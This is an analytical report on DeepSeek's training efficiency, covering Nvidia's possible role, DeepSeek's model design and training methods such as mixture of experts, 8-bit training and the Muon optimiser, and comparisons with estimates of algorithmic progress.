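Nvidia had a fairly short period in which it could have shaped V3's training. The training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about 57 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, so the run must have started by around the end of October 2024. Any help in the records that went into the training software before the run therefore came within about five months, and probably less, because DeepSeek had to finish its method for training with 8-bit numbers early enough to test it on two smaller models first. Nvidia's engineers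 could still have fixed problems during the run, but DeepSeek describes it as remarkably stable and says it never had to go back to an earlier saved version.

At least some of the material Moolenaar cites dates from after V3's training. Nvidia's materials mention using the "open-source DeepSeek-R1 model", which DeepSeek didn't release until January 2025. Nvidia also proposed offering DeepSeek as a NIM, a ready-made package for running a model on Nvidia chips. That proposal was about distributing a model, so it could not have saved any GPU-hours in training.

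It would be most informative to know when Nvidia's sentence about V3's GPU-hours was written. If it was written after DeepSeek's report came out, its author could have copied it from the report. An earlier date would show that Nvidia had inside knowledge of the project, but not that Nvidia made the training cheaper.

The design choices behind most of V3's savings are older than the records. V3's mixture-of-experts design and compressed form of attention both came from DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, which already used only 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters for each token. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* describes V3 as following an approach that DeepSeek had been developing for over a year. Nvidia might have helped with that earlier work too, but the records don't cover that period.

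### Which problems DeepSeek says it solved itself

DeepSeek's two papers are the best available accounts of who did the engineering, although the company has an interest in taking the credit. They describe HAI-LLM, a training framework that DeepSeek's own engineers built "from the ground up". Those engineers also wrote the code that moves tokens between machines, partly in PTX, a low-level instruction language for Nvidia's chips. V3's contributor list does not mention Nvidia or any other chip maker, but companies don't always credit suppliers for routine help.

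The clearest example is training with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's public Transformer Engine library already supported it, but according to Zhao and colleagues, nobody had used it for a large open-source model before V3. DeepSeek's engineers found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which caused errors of up to nearly 2 percent in one test. So after every 128 numbers, they moved the running totals to another part of the chip that adds more precisely. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error from 16-bit training.

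According to DeepSeek's report, the idea of moving the totals came from CUTLASS, another public Nvidia library. The report also criticises some existing software, such as Transformer Engine, for using the less precise addition by default. DeepSeek's method also differed from Transformer Engine in its 8-bit format and in how it scaled the numbers. This looks more like the work of a customer who knew Nvidia's public software well and went beyond it than like a method Nvidia's engineers had designed with DeepSeek.

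Some evidence points the other way. Zhao and colleagues describe the inside of the H800's arithmetic units in great detail, including how many bits its registers hold for each part of a number. DeepSeek could have worked this out by experiment, and it wrote in its first report that it "observed" the limited precision in its own tests. But Nvidia's engineers could also have explained it, and readers can't tell from the paper which happened.

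Nvidia's public software was clearly important in some places. DeepSeek connected its chips with a network that it estimated to cost about $4,400 per connection, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer design. In a test with 2,048 chips, V3 trained on 272.8 billion tokens a day with this network and 272.5 billion with a more standard one. The two networks also performed similarly in communication tests, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a feature of NCCL, Nvidia's free library for moving data between chips. To run the finished model, DeepSeek also used an Nvidia technology that lets GPUs send data over the network without waiting for the main processor.

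Other problems remained unsolved. V3's training used 20 of each H800's 132 blocks of processing units just to move data, and DeepSeek asked chip makers to build separate hardware for that job, one of many such requests in its papers. Its engineers also invented a more compact number format that did well in tests, but they dropped it because converting numbers to and from it would have added 50 to 100 percent overhead to communication on that generation of chips. Closer joint design with Nvidia might have solved some of these problems in a later chip, but it couldn't have changed the H800s that DeepSeek already had.

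One of DeepSeek's requests, that chips handle separate scaling factors for small groups of numbers, resembles a feature of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. DeepSeek could have learned about the approach from public documents, which its report cites. Researchers had published the approach in 2023, and Nvidia had announced Blackwell's support for it before V3 came out. The resemblance therefore doesn't show that the two companies were exchanging ideas.

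### An upper limit on what the help saved

Even without the records, we can estimate roughly how much Nvidia's help could have mattered. Overlapping communication with calculation and training with 8-bit numbers each cut V3's pre-training time by at most half. If DeepSeek could have achieved neither saving without Nvidia's engineers, pre-training without their help would have taken up to about 10.7 million GPU-hours instead of 2.7 million.

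That is still only about a third of the 30.84 million hours Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, so vendor help can't explain most of the gap between the two models. It could still have made a difference to DeepSeek, because pre-training on the same 2,048 chips would have lasted about seven months rather than two, and DeepSeek might have settled for a smaller model.

Nvidia's contribution was probably much smaller than this limit. DeepSeek's papers explain in detail how its own staff achieved both savings, and the published evidence doesn't identify any code that Nvidia's engineers wrote or improved for V3. It would still be hard to rule out that Nvidia's help saved 10 or 20 percent of the GPU-hours, because modest code tuning could do that without leaving a trace in DeepSeek's papers.

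### Huawei's engineers and DeepSeek

DeepSeek's experience with Huawei shows that help from a chip maker may not be enough. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a successful training run on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei engineers. The report relied on unnamed sources, and outsiders don't know exactly what went wrong. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek got more direct help from Huawei than anyone has documented it getting from Nvidia, but the results were worse.

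Nvidia's help may still have been important. Ascend chips have slower links and less mature software, so engineers have more to fix before a large run can work. Nvidia's engineers had fixed many similar problems years earlier, and every customer gets those fixes in libraries such as NCCL and CUTLASS. This public software may well have been Nvidia's largest contribution to V3. If so, that contribution counts as part of the benefit of having Nvidia chips, and restricting technical support would do little to remove it.

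Z.ai says it trained GLM-Image without Nvidia GPUs, and Meituan says the same of LongCat-2.0. These claims suggest that the failed run was due more to the state of Huawei's chips and software at the time than to a permanent limit. But neither claim shows how much the chip makers' engineers helped, and an image model like GLM-Image may be easier to train than a large language model.

Before releasing V4, DeepSeek gave Huawei and other Chinese chip makers several weeks to adapt their software to the model but gave Nvidia and AMD no early access, according to two unnamed sources cited by Reuters. Ben Bajarin, who heads the research firm Creative Strategies, expected little effect on the American companies because few businesses run DeepSeek's models and because AI coding tools have cut the time needed to make software run well on a chip "from months to weeks". If he is right about the tools,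 labs will also depend less on chip makers' engineers than they did when DeepSeek trained V3.

Huawei's early access was for running V4, so it doesn't show that Huawei helped train the model. An American official had told Reuters that DeepSeek planned to claim publicly that it had trained V4 on Huawei's chips. The traces in V4's weights suggest that it was trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips instead. If DeepSeek obtained those chips without authorisation, as the same official alleged, it could hardly have asked Nvidia for much support with them. V4 would then be a rare case of a large DeepSeek model trained on Nvidia hardware with little direct help from Nvidia. But without V4's GPU-hours, nobody can say whether its training was less efficient than V3's.

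### The code DeepSeek gave away

DeepSeek has also shared its own code, some of which Nvidia has since used. It has released much of the low-level code behind V3, including DeepEP, which moves tokens between the chips that hold different experts, and DeepGEMM, which multiplies 8-bit numbers. It also published its DualPipe scheduling method and 3FS, its file system for storing data across many machines.

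DeepSeek's released code is better evidence about its abilities than its papers, because other engineers can run it. In DeepSeek's tests, DeepEP moved more than 40 gigabytes per second for each GPU, close to the network's practical limit, and anyone with similar hardware can check that figure. But the code can't show who had the ideas, since an Nvidia engineer might have suggested a change that a DeepSeek employee then wrote and published.

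According to Moolenaar's letter, Nvidia's materials also describe using DeepSeek's R1 model to write GPU code for attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. Moolenaar considers this a security risk. It is also consistent with his quotation from Nvidia that it worked with DeepSeek partly to "improve NVIDIA's products". Nvidia would have had a commercial reason to study DeepSeek's work closely even if Nvidia's engineers contributed little to it.

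### Documents that could settle the question

A few kinds of record would show much more than the two quotations do:

- The Nvidia documents that contain the quotations, with their dates and the surrounding text.
- Emails or support requests from before November 2024 that show what DeepSeek asked for and what Nvidia's engineers did.
- The change history of HAI-LLM, with measurements of training speed before and after any change that came from Nvidia.
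- The number of hours Nvidia's engineers spent on DeepSeek, compared with the hours they spent on American labs.

The change history would be the most useful because it could be used to measure how much the help contributed. The comparison with American labs would show whether DeepSeek got special treatment. An internal Nvidia report containing only praise for its own staff would be weaker evidence, since people who support a customer have a reason to claim part of its success.

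The committee does not appear to have published any of the Nvidia records. The press release that went with the letter, House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), links only to the letter, and none of the letter's eight footnotes cites an Nvidia document.

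## The model designs and training methods that cut computing needs

Pre-training DeepSeek's V3 took less than a tenth of the operations that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, mainly because of V3's design. DeepSeek's other methods reduce the chip time each operation takes, keep chips from sitting idle while data arrives, or shrink the memory a finished model needs. Researchers elsewhere had published early forms of nearly all of these methods, and most would help a lab with unrestricted chips just as much. The evidence for how much each method saves is uneven, and it is limited for the one that probably saved the most.

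### Mixture of experts

Each layer of a standard language model has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block that processes each token separately. In a dense model such as Llama 3.1, every token goes through the whole feed-forward block. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that block with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

V3 has 61 layers, and 58 of them contain 257 experts each. In each of those layers, one expert processes every token. The router scores the other 256 by comparing the numbers that represent the token with those that represent each expert, and the eight with the highest scores also process it. Each expert has about 44 million parameters, based on the dimensions in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, so the experts hold about 656 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. The nine experts used in each layer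 hold about 23 billion across all 58 layers. Attention and the other shared parts add about 14 billion, for a total of 37 billion parameters used per token.

Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced this kind of layer for large language models in 2017. DeepSeek divided the experts more finely than earlier designs and added the expert that sees every token. The share of parameters its models use fell from 9 percent in V2 to 5.5 percent in V3 and 3 percent in V4-Pro. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists 2.8 trillion parameters for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which uses under 4 percent of them.

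The exact amount of computing the design saves is hard to determine. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would need 18 times as many operations per token as V3, but it would probably also be more capable. A fair test would compare V3 with the smallest dense model that performs as well after training on the same text, and DeepSeek's report doesn't include one. The closest substitute is DeepSeek's own comparison of V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, both before post-training. V3 scored 87.1 against Llama's 84.4 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 61.6 against 49.0 on the MATH benchmark. Llama was slightly better at predicting ordinary text, with an error of 0.542 bits per byte against V3's 0.548.

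V3 therefore seems to match a dense model of roughly Llama's size. But DeepSeek had raised the share of mathematics and code in its training text, which probably explains part of V3's lead in those subjects. The elevenfold difference in compute is due to the training data as well as the model's design.

Labs that face no chip restrictions use mixture of experts too. Meta adopted it for Llama 4, as *LIMINAL* (2025) notes, and Meta could buy any chip it wanted. If anything, slow links between chips make the design harder to use, because each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts.

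### Keeping the experts equally busy

Without correction, a router tends to send too many tokens to a few experts. The chips that hold those experts fall behind while the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven load to the training error, but a strong penalty also pushes the router away from the best expert for each token.

DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bonus instead. The router adds the bonus to the expert's score when it chooses the top eight. After every training step, the software lowers each overloaded expert's bonus by 0.001 and raises each underused expert's bonus by the same amount. The bonus affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their output gets. DeepSeek kept only a tiny penalty, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single passage.

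DeepSeek ran ablations on this method and on multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict the next two tokens at each position instead of one. Gloeckle and colleagues had proposed predicting several tokens in 2024, with separate predictions made in parallel. DeepSeek instead made each prediction build on the one before. The table shows results without and with each method.

| Method added | Total parameters and training text | Text prediction error (bits per byte) | MMLU | HumanEval (programming) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
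|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable bonus | 15.7 billion, 1.33 trillion tokens | 0.727 → 0.724 | 51.0 → 51.8 | 22.0 → 22.6 | 27.1 → 29.6 |
| Adjustable bonus | 228.7 billion, 578 billion tokens | 0.656 → 0.652 | 68.3 → 67.2 | 40.2 → 46.3 | 70.7 → 74.5 |
| Multi-token prediction | 15.7 billion, 1.33 trillion tokens | 0.729 → 0.729 | 50.0 → 53.3 | 20.7 → 26.8 | 25.4 → 31.4 |
| Multi-token prediction | 228.7 billion, 540 billion tokens | 0.658 → 0.657 | 67.5 → 66.6 | 44.5 → 53.7 | 72.3 → 74.0 |

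Both methods helped on most benchmarks, but the gains were modest and uneven. MMLU scores fell slightly in both of the larger tests. The biggest gain, 9 points on HumanEval, amounts to about 15 of that benchmark's 164 problems. DeepSeek compared scores at about the same compute and did not estimate how much compute a lab would save by using the methods to reach the old scores.

In a further test on models with 1 billion parameters, the error was 2.258 when DeepSeek applied the usual penalty to each passage separately. It was 2.253 with the bonus, and also 2.253 when a penalty was applied to a whole batch of passages at once. Models with 3 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The benefit therefore seems to come from letting the load vary between passages, so that experts can specialise, and a lab could get it without DeepSeek's bonus.

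Each of the larger ablations took about 2 percent of V3's training compute, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. But all the comparisons DeepSeek published in its report, including those for 8-bit training, add up to as much as a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. The $5.576 million figure excludes them.

### Multi-head latent attention

When a model writes an answer, each new token depends on all the earlier ones. For every token, attention computes a "key", which is used to calculate how relevant the token is to later ones, and a "value", which holds the information passed to them. Many units called heads do this in parallel. The server stores the keys and values in a cache to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

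V3 has 128 heads. With standard attention, each would store a key and a value of 128 numbers for every token in every layer:

128 heads × 128 numbers × 2 = 32,768 numbers

Latent attention stores a compressed summary of 512 numbers that all the heads share, and the model reconstructs each head's keys and values from it. Another 64 numbers record the token's position:

512 + 64 = 576 numbers

DeepSeek's V3 caches about 57 times fewer numbers than it would with standard attention. At two bytes per number, a text of 128,000 tokens would need about 9 gigabytes of cache across V3's 61 layers, compared with 512 gigabytes for standard attention. The larger cache would fill the memory of more than six of DeepSeek's chips for a single user.

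However, other large models had already moved away from standard attention. In multi-query attention, which Shazeer proposed in 2019, all the heads share one set of keys and values. In grouped-query attention, which Llama uses, small groups of heads share a set. A common version keeps eight sets, or 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, which takes about 3.6 times as much memory as latent attention. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) argues that latent attention also has better quality, since the two sharing methods perform worse than standard attention, while latent attention outperformed it in DeepSeek's V2.

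DeepSeek introduced latent attention with V2 in 2024, and V3's report relies on that earlier validation instead of a new ablation. The saving comes mainly when the model generates text. In pre-training, the model processes whole passages at once and doesn't need a growing cache, so latent attention explains little of V3's low GPU-hours. It matters more for reinforcement learning, where the model generates many long attempts. Any lab would benefit from it, and the H800's restrictions did not affect its memory.

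### Training with 8-bit numbers

In theory, an H800 multiplies 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, but an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Software normally scales a whole table of numbers by one factor so that the largest just fits the 8-bit range. A single unusually large number then makes that factor so small that many of the others round to the same value or to zero.

DeepSeek used a separate scaling factor for each group of 128 intermediate results and each block of 128 by 128 parameters, so an extreme value reduces accuracy only within its own group or block. It kept the most sensitive parts, including attention and the router, at higher precision.

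DeepSeek compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on two test models, one with about 16 billion parameters trained on 1.33 trillion tokens and one with about 230 billion parameters trained on 0.9 trillion tokens. For both models, the error with 8-bit training stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit error. In another test, DeepSeek scaled one set of intermediate results in square blocks, as it did the parameters, and the smaller model's training broke down in a run of about 300 billion tokens. This shows that the finer scaling was necessary.

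All these tests measured quality, and DeepSeek didn't publish a speed comparison. The actual speedup must be less than double because some of the work still uses higher precision. Using 8-bit numbers also cuts traffic between chips. V3 sends each number to the experts as one byte and gets each one back as two, which is a quarter less data than using two bytes each way.

Researchers from Nvidia and other chip companies described 8-bit formats for training in 2022, and a team published a system for training language models with them in 2023. DeepSeek added the finer scaling and the more precise addition. The imprecise addition its engineers worked around is a flaw of the whole Hopper generation, including the H100, so an American lab could have used the same fix.

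### Hiding communication behind calculation

DeepSeek spread the experts of each V3 layer over 64 chips in eight machines. It also divided the layers into 16 stages on different chips, with work passing from one stage to the next. A stage sits idle at the start of each batch until work reaches it, and again at the end once it has finished.

DualPipe, DeepSeek's schedule for overlapping calculation with communication, feeds work into the pipeline from both ends. It pairs each piece moving forward through the model with one moving backward and overlaps the two. DualPipe combines ideas from a two-way schedule that Li and Hoefler published in 2021 and a 2023 schedule by Qi and colleagues that removes most idle time by postponing part of the backward work.

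The formulas in DeepSeek's report show that DualPipe improves on Qi's method mainly by overlapping communication with calculation. If a forward step takes one unit of time, a backward step takes two, and communication takes none, each chip in a 16-stage pipeline is idle for 15 units per batch under Qi's method and 14 under DualPipe. If communication takes as long as calculation, as it roughly did in V3, the idle time is 60 units under Qi's method and 28 under DualPipe. The overlap also saves time during the rest of the batch, and that saving is far larger. DeepSeek did not publish a run without DualPipe, so the saving of up to half of V3's GPU-hours is inferred from the ratio of communication time to calculation time.

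The H800's slow links indirectly made this more valuable. Nvidia had slowed the links inside a machine, which carried 160 gigabytes per second in DeepSeek's cluster. The network between machines carried 50, a normal speed that matched Meta's H100 clusters for Llama 3. But Meta could split each layer's calculations across the eight chips in a machine, which requires very frequent exchanges over the internal links. DeepSeek's engineers avoided that approach because of its overhead, which would have been even greater on H800s. They relied instead on stages and scattered experts, which left them with more traffic to hide.

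DeepSeek also reduced the traffic by sending each token to at most four machines, and only once to each. Links inside the machine then pass the token to the right chips. A formula in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) allows a rough estimate of how much the four-machine limit helped. With V3's experts and eight copies of each token, a 50-gigabyte-per-second link could keep up with a chip doing about 205 trillion operations per second, but V3's chips averaged 343 trillion. Sending at most four copies doubles the rate the link can support to about 410 trillion, just enough to keep the chips busy. The formula covers only the forward pass through the experts, so the real limits would differ somewhat.

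For V4, DeepSeek made the overlap even finer. It divides the experts into small waves and starts calculating for one wave while the next wave's tokens are on their way. In tests of running the model, DeepSeek measured speeds 1.5 to 1.73 times those of strong software without this kind of overlap, and up to 1.96 times for work such as generating attempts in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek says it validated the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

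### Reinforcement learning without a second model

In reinforcement learning, the training software compares the result of each attempt with the result expected. Proximal policy optimisation, a method OpenAI researchers published in 2017, trains a second model, the critic, to estimate how well the main model will do. The critic is usually as large as the main model, so using one for V3 could have meant storing and training another 671 billion parameters.

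Group relative policy optimisation, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, does without the critic. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and the software compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four attempts is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempt more likely and the others less likely, but limits how much the model can change in one step. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, their rewards are the same, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

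DeepSeek's V3 report has no ablation comparing the computing needed for training with and without a critic. In early 2025, training without one could have saved only a small amount of computing relative to pre-training. R1-Zero and R1 together took 142,000 GPU-hours to train, so even if a critic had doubled that, the extra hours would have been about 5 percent of V3's total. Leaving out the critic became more valuable as labs put more of their computing into reinforcement learning, and it would help any lab, whatever chips it has.

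DeepSeek still used the method for V4, but differently. It trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, then used distillation to train one model to imitate more than ten of its own specialists.

### Sparse attention and the V4 design

Standard attention takes a lot of computation for long texts. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the work, because there are twice as many tokens and each is compared with, on average, twice as many earlier ones. Sparse attention compares each token with only a selection of the earlier ones. OpenAI researchers published an early version in 2019 that selected tokens in fixed patterns.

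DeepSeek trained V3.2, released in December 2025, to select which earlier tokens to attend to. A small component called the "lightning indexer" scores each earlier token for relevance, and the model then applies full attention only to the highest-scoring ones. The indexer uses little compute, but it still has to scan the whole text.

V4 shortens the text before it searches. It alternates between two kinds of attention layer:

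- Compressed sparse attention merges the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry. The indexer scans these entries, and V4-Pro attends to the best 1,024.
- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries.

Both kinds of layer also attend to the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. For a text of a million tokens, the indexer in the first kind scans 250,000 entries and picks 1,024 for full attention, while the second kind attends to about 7,800 entries. Outsiders can check this structure in the published model. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes 21 layers of the first kind and 20 of the second in V4-Flash.

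DeepSeek estimates that, to produce a token with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the operations and 10 percent of the cache that V3.2 needs. For the smaller V4-Flash, the figures are 10 percent and 7 percent. These estimates are for running the models at the longest length they support, where the method has the greatest effect. At about 4,000 tokens, the length used at the start of V4's training, compression leaves about 1,000 entries, so V4-Pro's selection would keep essentially all of them. DeepSeek started training with dense attention and introduced the sparse version when it lengthened the training texts to 64,000 tokens. The 27 percent figure is therefore a poor measure of how much the design saved in pre-training.

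V4-Flash offers better evidence on training. It uses 13 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens, which works out to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three-quarters of V3's compute. In DeepSeek's tests before post-training, it scored higher than V3.2, a model of V3's size, on 17 of 24 benchmarks. It did worse on some of the harder mathematics and programming tests, such as MATH, where it scored 57.4 against 60.5. V4-Flash had a new attention mechanism, a new optimiser and more than twice as much training text as V3, and DeepSeek's report has no ablation section to separate their effects.

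Other changes in V4 increase the computing needed. Most models carry information from layer to layer in a single stream of numbers. Zhu and colleagues had proposed several parallel streams with learned mixing between them, but DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable. DeepSeek therefore restricted the mixing so that it can't amplify the signal. The four streams in V4 lengthen each overlapped pipeline step by 6.7 percent, which is worthwhile only if they improve the model more than using the same compute elsewhere would.

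V4's training was also less smooth than V3's. The error sometimes jumped, and returning to an earlier saved version didn't prevent further jumps. DeepSeek found two remedies, although it could not fully explain why they worked. One limits extreme values inside the experts. The other makes the router use slightly older parameters than the rest of the model. This slows training by about 20 percent while it is active, so DeepSeek switched it on only after a jump.

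V4 also stores its experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers. That saves memory, but current chips multiply a 4-bit number by an 8-bit number no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek thinks future hardware could be a third more efficient at multiplying 4-bit by 8-bit numbers.

### Moonshot and the Muon optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its parameters. The usual one, AdamW, sets the size of the change for each parameter separately, while Muon adjusts a whole table of parameters together. The changes computed during training are often much stronger in a few directions than in the others, and Muon evens them out so that the model also learns from the weaker ones. It does this with a short series of matrix multiplications, ten rounds in V4.

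*Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) credits the optimiser to Keller Jordan and colleagues, who published it in 2024. Moonshot made it work for large language models. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot's researchers added weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and adjusted the size of the changes to each table of parameters. They then trained Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. The model has 16 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token.

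Moonshot reported that the Muon optimizer reaches the same error as the AdamW optimizer with about half the compute. Muon is the only method here with a direct estimate of the training compute it saves. In a separate test on models with latent attention and a mixture of experts, Muon needed 48 to 52 percent of AdamW's operations (*Muon*, 2025). Another group had already found that Muon had an advantage in models of up to 4 billion parameters.

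It is unclear whether the saving is as large at full scale. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that Moonshot's result applies to compute-optimal training, which balances model size and the amount of training text to get the lowest error for a given amount of computing. For dense models, that is roughly 20 tokens per parameter. V4-Flash trained on more than 100 tokens for each of its 284 billion parameters, and many more per active parameter. Muon also does extra arithmetic at each step, which made training up to 20 percent slower in one small fine-tuning test, though it needs only half as much memory for its running averages.

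If Muon's twofold saving held for V4-Flash, training the model equally well with AdamW would have taken about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴. Muon alone could then explain much of why the smaller model did so well.

Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2 but added a limit on how strongly attention can focus on particular tokens, because sudden surges in that focus had caused errors to jump. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists K2, Z.ai's GLM models and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models that adopted Muon. DeepSeek cites both Jordan's and Moonshot's work. It didn't need Moonshot's limit because V4's attention already keeps the numbers that determine this focus in a narrow range.

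### Which methods depend on the chips

| Method | Origin, and what the Chinese lab added | What it saves | Evidence | Does it depend on the chip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Google, 2017; DeepSeek made the experts smaller and changed the balancing | Operations per token | Comparison with Llama on different data; ablations of balancing at up to 228.7 billion parameters | No, though slow links make it harder |
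| Latent attention | DeepSeek, 2024, after Google's multi-query attention | Memory when the model runs | Exact arithmetic; DeepSeek cites V2 for quality | No |
| 8-bit training | Chip companies' formats, 2022; DeepSeek added finer scaling and more precise addition | Calculation time, memory and traffic | Quality tested at 16 and 230 billion parameters; speed gain theoretical | Needs 8-bit hardware, which the H100 and H800 both have |
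| DualPipe | Earlier schedules from 2021 and 2023; DeepSeek added the overlap of forward and backward work | Waiting time | Formulas and the measured ratio of communication to calculation | Worth more when links are slow |
| Four-machine limit | DeepSeek, extending a similar limit in V2 | Network traffic | Link speeds | Yes, it fits a particular cluster |
| Group relative policy optimisation | DeepSeek, 2024, from OpenAI's method of 2017 | A second model in reinforcement learning | No cost ablation in V3's report | No |
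| Sparse and compressed attention | OpenAI, 2019; DeepSeek added learned selection and compression | Operations and memory for long texts | DeepSeek's estimate at a million tokens | No |
| Muon | Jordan and colleagues, 2024; Moonshot adapted it to large models | About half of training compute | Tests on much smaller models than V4 | No |

Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek aligned every design decision in V3 with the limits of its hardware. But a method chosen for a weak chip can be just as useful on a strong one, because memory and network speed limit every large cluster, including those with H100s.

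Only a few details, including the four-machine limit and the hand-written code for moving tokens between machines, look like fixes for a particular cluster. These fixes kept V3's chips from sitting idle but didn't reduce the number of operations that training required.

DeepSeek removed the four-machine limit in V4 and redesigned how it divides work between chips, but hasn't explained why. The traces in V4's weights point to Blackwell chips, which have much faster links than the H800, and V4's wider experts do more calculation for each byte they receive. Either change would have made the limit less necessary. DeepSeek kept the mixture of experts and multi-token prediction, which save computing or improve the model on any hardware.

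## Ordinary progress or innovation forced by scarcity

AI developers everywhere keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. To judge how much of DeepSeek's savings in computing power came from the chip restrictions, one has to know how much ordinary research would have saved anyway. Published estimates of ordinary progress range from no reduction in the computing power needed to a fiftyfold reduction every year, so whether a model looks like a breakthrough or a routine improvement depends on the estimate used.

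### How researchers measure progress in methods

The usual measure of a new method's benefit is compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise for the old method to match the new one's performance. If a lab needs 10²³ operations to reach a given error with an old method and 2.5 × 10²² with a new one, the gain is 4.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed one part at a time in a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Most changes cut compute by a factor of less than 2. Multiplying the separate estimates, including one for the switch from an older design, gives a factor of 21.7, but all the changes together gave only 7.9 because the gains overlapped. Multiplying the published compute savings from DeepSeek's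 methods will probably overstate their joint effect for the same reason.

The other approach uses the record of released models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They assumed that:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a generation share their methods and data but differ in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a lab would have to multiply its compute by:

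e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

On this central estimate, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls about sixfold a year. The range is 1 to 50, mostly because k is so uncertain. Using Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it.

Older estimates are lower. The best known, from 2024, is 2.8 times a year from 2012 to 2023, which is the same rate as the eight-month halving that RAND cites. Gundlach and colleagues could account for only about 2.1 times a year over the same period.

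### Testing DeepSeek's models against the trend

These rates give a simple test. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a model released t years after an equally capable one should need r^t times less.

DeepSeek's V4-Flash came out 21 months after Llama 3.1 405B and used about one-fifteenth of the training compute. It is probably at least as capable, since V3 roughly matched Llama before post-training and V4-Flash beat V3's successor on most tests. The table shows the reduction in training compute that each rate predicts for V4-Flash and for V3, which came out only five months after Llama.

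| Yearly rate r | Expected saving for V3 (5 months) | Expected saving for V4-Flash (21 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1.4 times | 3.7 times |
| 3 | 1.6 times | 6.8 times |
| 4 | 1.8 times | 11 times |
| 6 | 2.1 times | 23 times |
| 50 | 5.1 times | 940 times |
| Actual saving | 11.5 times | 15 times |

V4-Flash saved more than twice as much compute as the trend predicts if the trend is threefold a year, but a third less than predicted if it is sixfold. Both rates are well within the published range, so we can't tell from this test whether V4-Flash is exceptional.

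V3's saving is larger than any of these rates predicts. Efficiency would have to improve about 350-fold a year for V3 to be on trend. But over such a short gap, the test mostly measures how far Llama was from the most efficient methods of its day, and Meta had deliberately avoided mixture of experts. A fairer comparison would be with the most efficient earlier model of the same quality, but that model may well have been American, and the leading American labs rarely publish their training compute.

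Mixture of experts may not explain the whole gap with Llama either. Gundlach and colleagues used earlier studies' estimate that it makes training about twice as efficient. That estimate may be too low for V3, because their study stops in 2023, before DeepSeek published its design with finer-grained experts. If the estimate is roughly right, better training data and other changes must account for much of the remaining gap.

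### Amodei's argument that V3 was near the trend

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared V3 with his own company's model in January 2025. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he reasoned as follows:

- The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year.
- V3 should therefore cost 3 to 4 times less than American models developed about a year earlier, such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
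- V3 was also worse than those models, by an amount that he put at a factor of about 2 in training cost.
- A cost about 8 times lower would therefore be "on trend".

Amodei said that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train but gave no exact figure. V3's final run cost $5.6 million, so the saving would be about 5 times if Sonnet cost $30 million and about 9 times if it cost $50 million. With his allowance for quality, the expected saving after one year is twice the yearly rate r, which is 6 times at r = 3, 8 at r = 4 and 12 at r = 6. V3 then looks ordinary at 3 or 4, somewhat behind at 6, and clearly ahead of the trend only at the lowest rates.

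The allowance for quality is the weakest step, because it rests on Amodei's own judgement of a competitor's model. Without it, a ninefold saving would be more than twice what his fourfold trend predicts. The fourfold rate is also a guess, and it seems to include better hardware and engineering as well as better methods, so it isn't strictly comparable with the estimates for compute alone.

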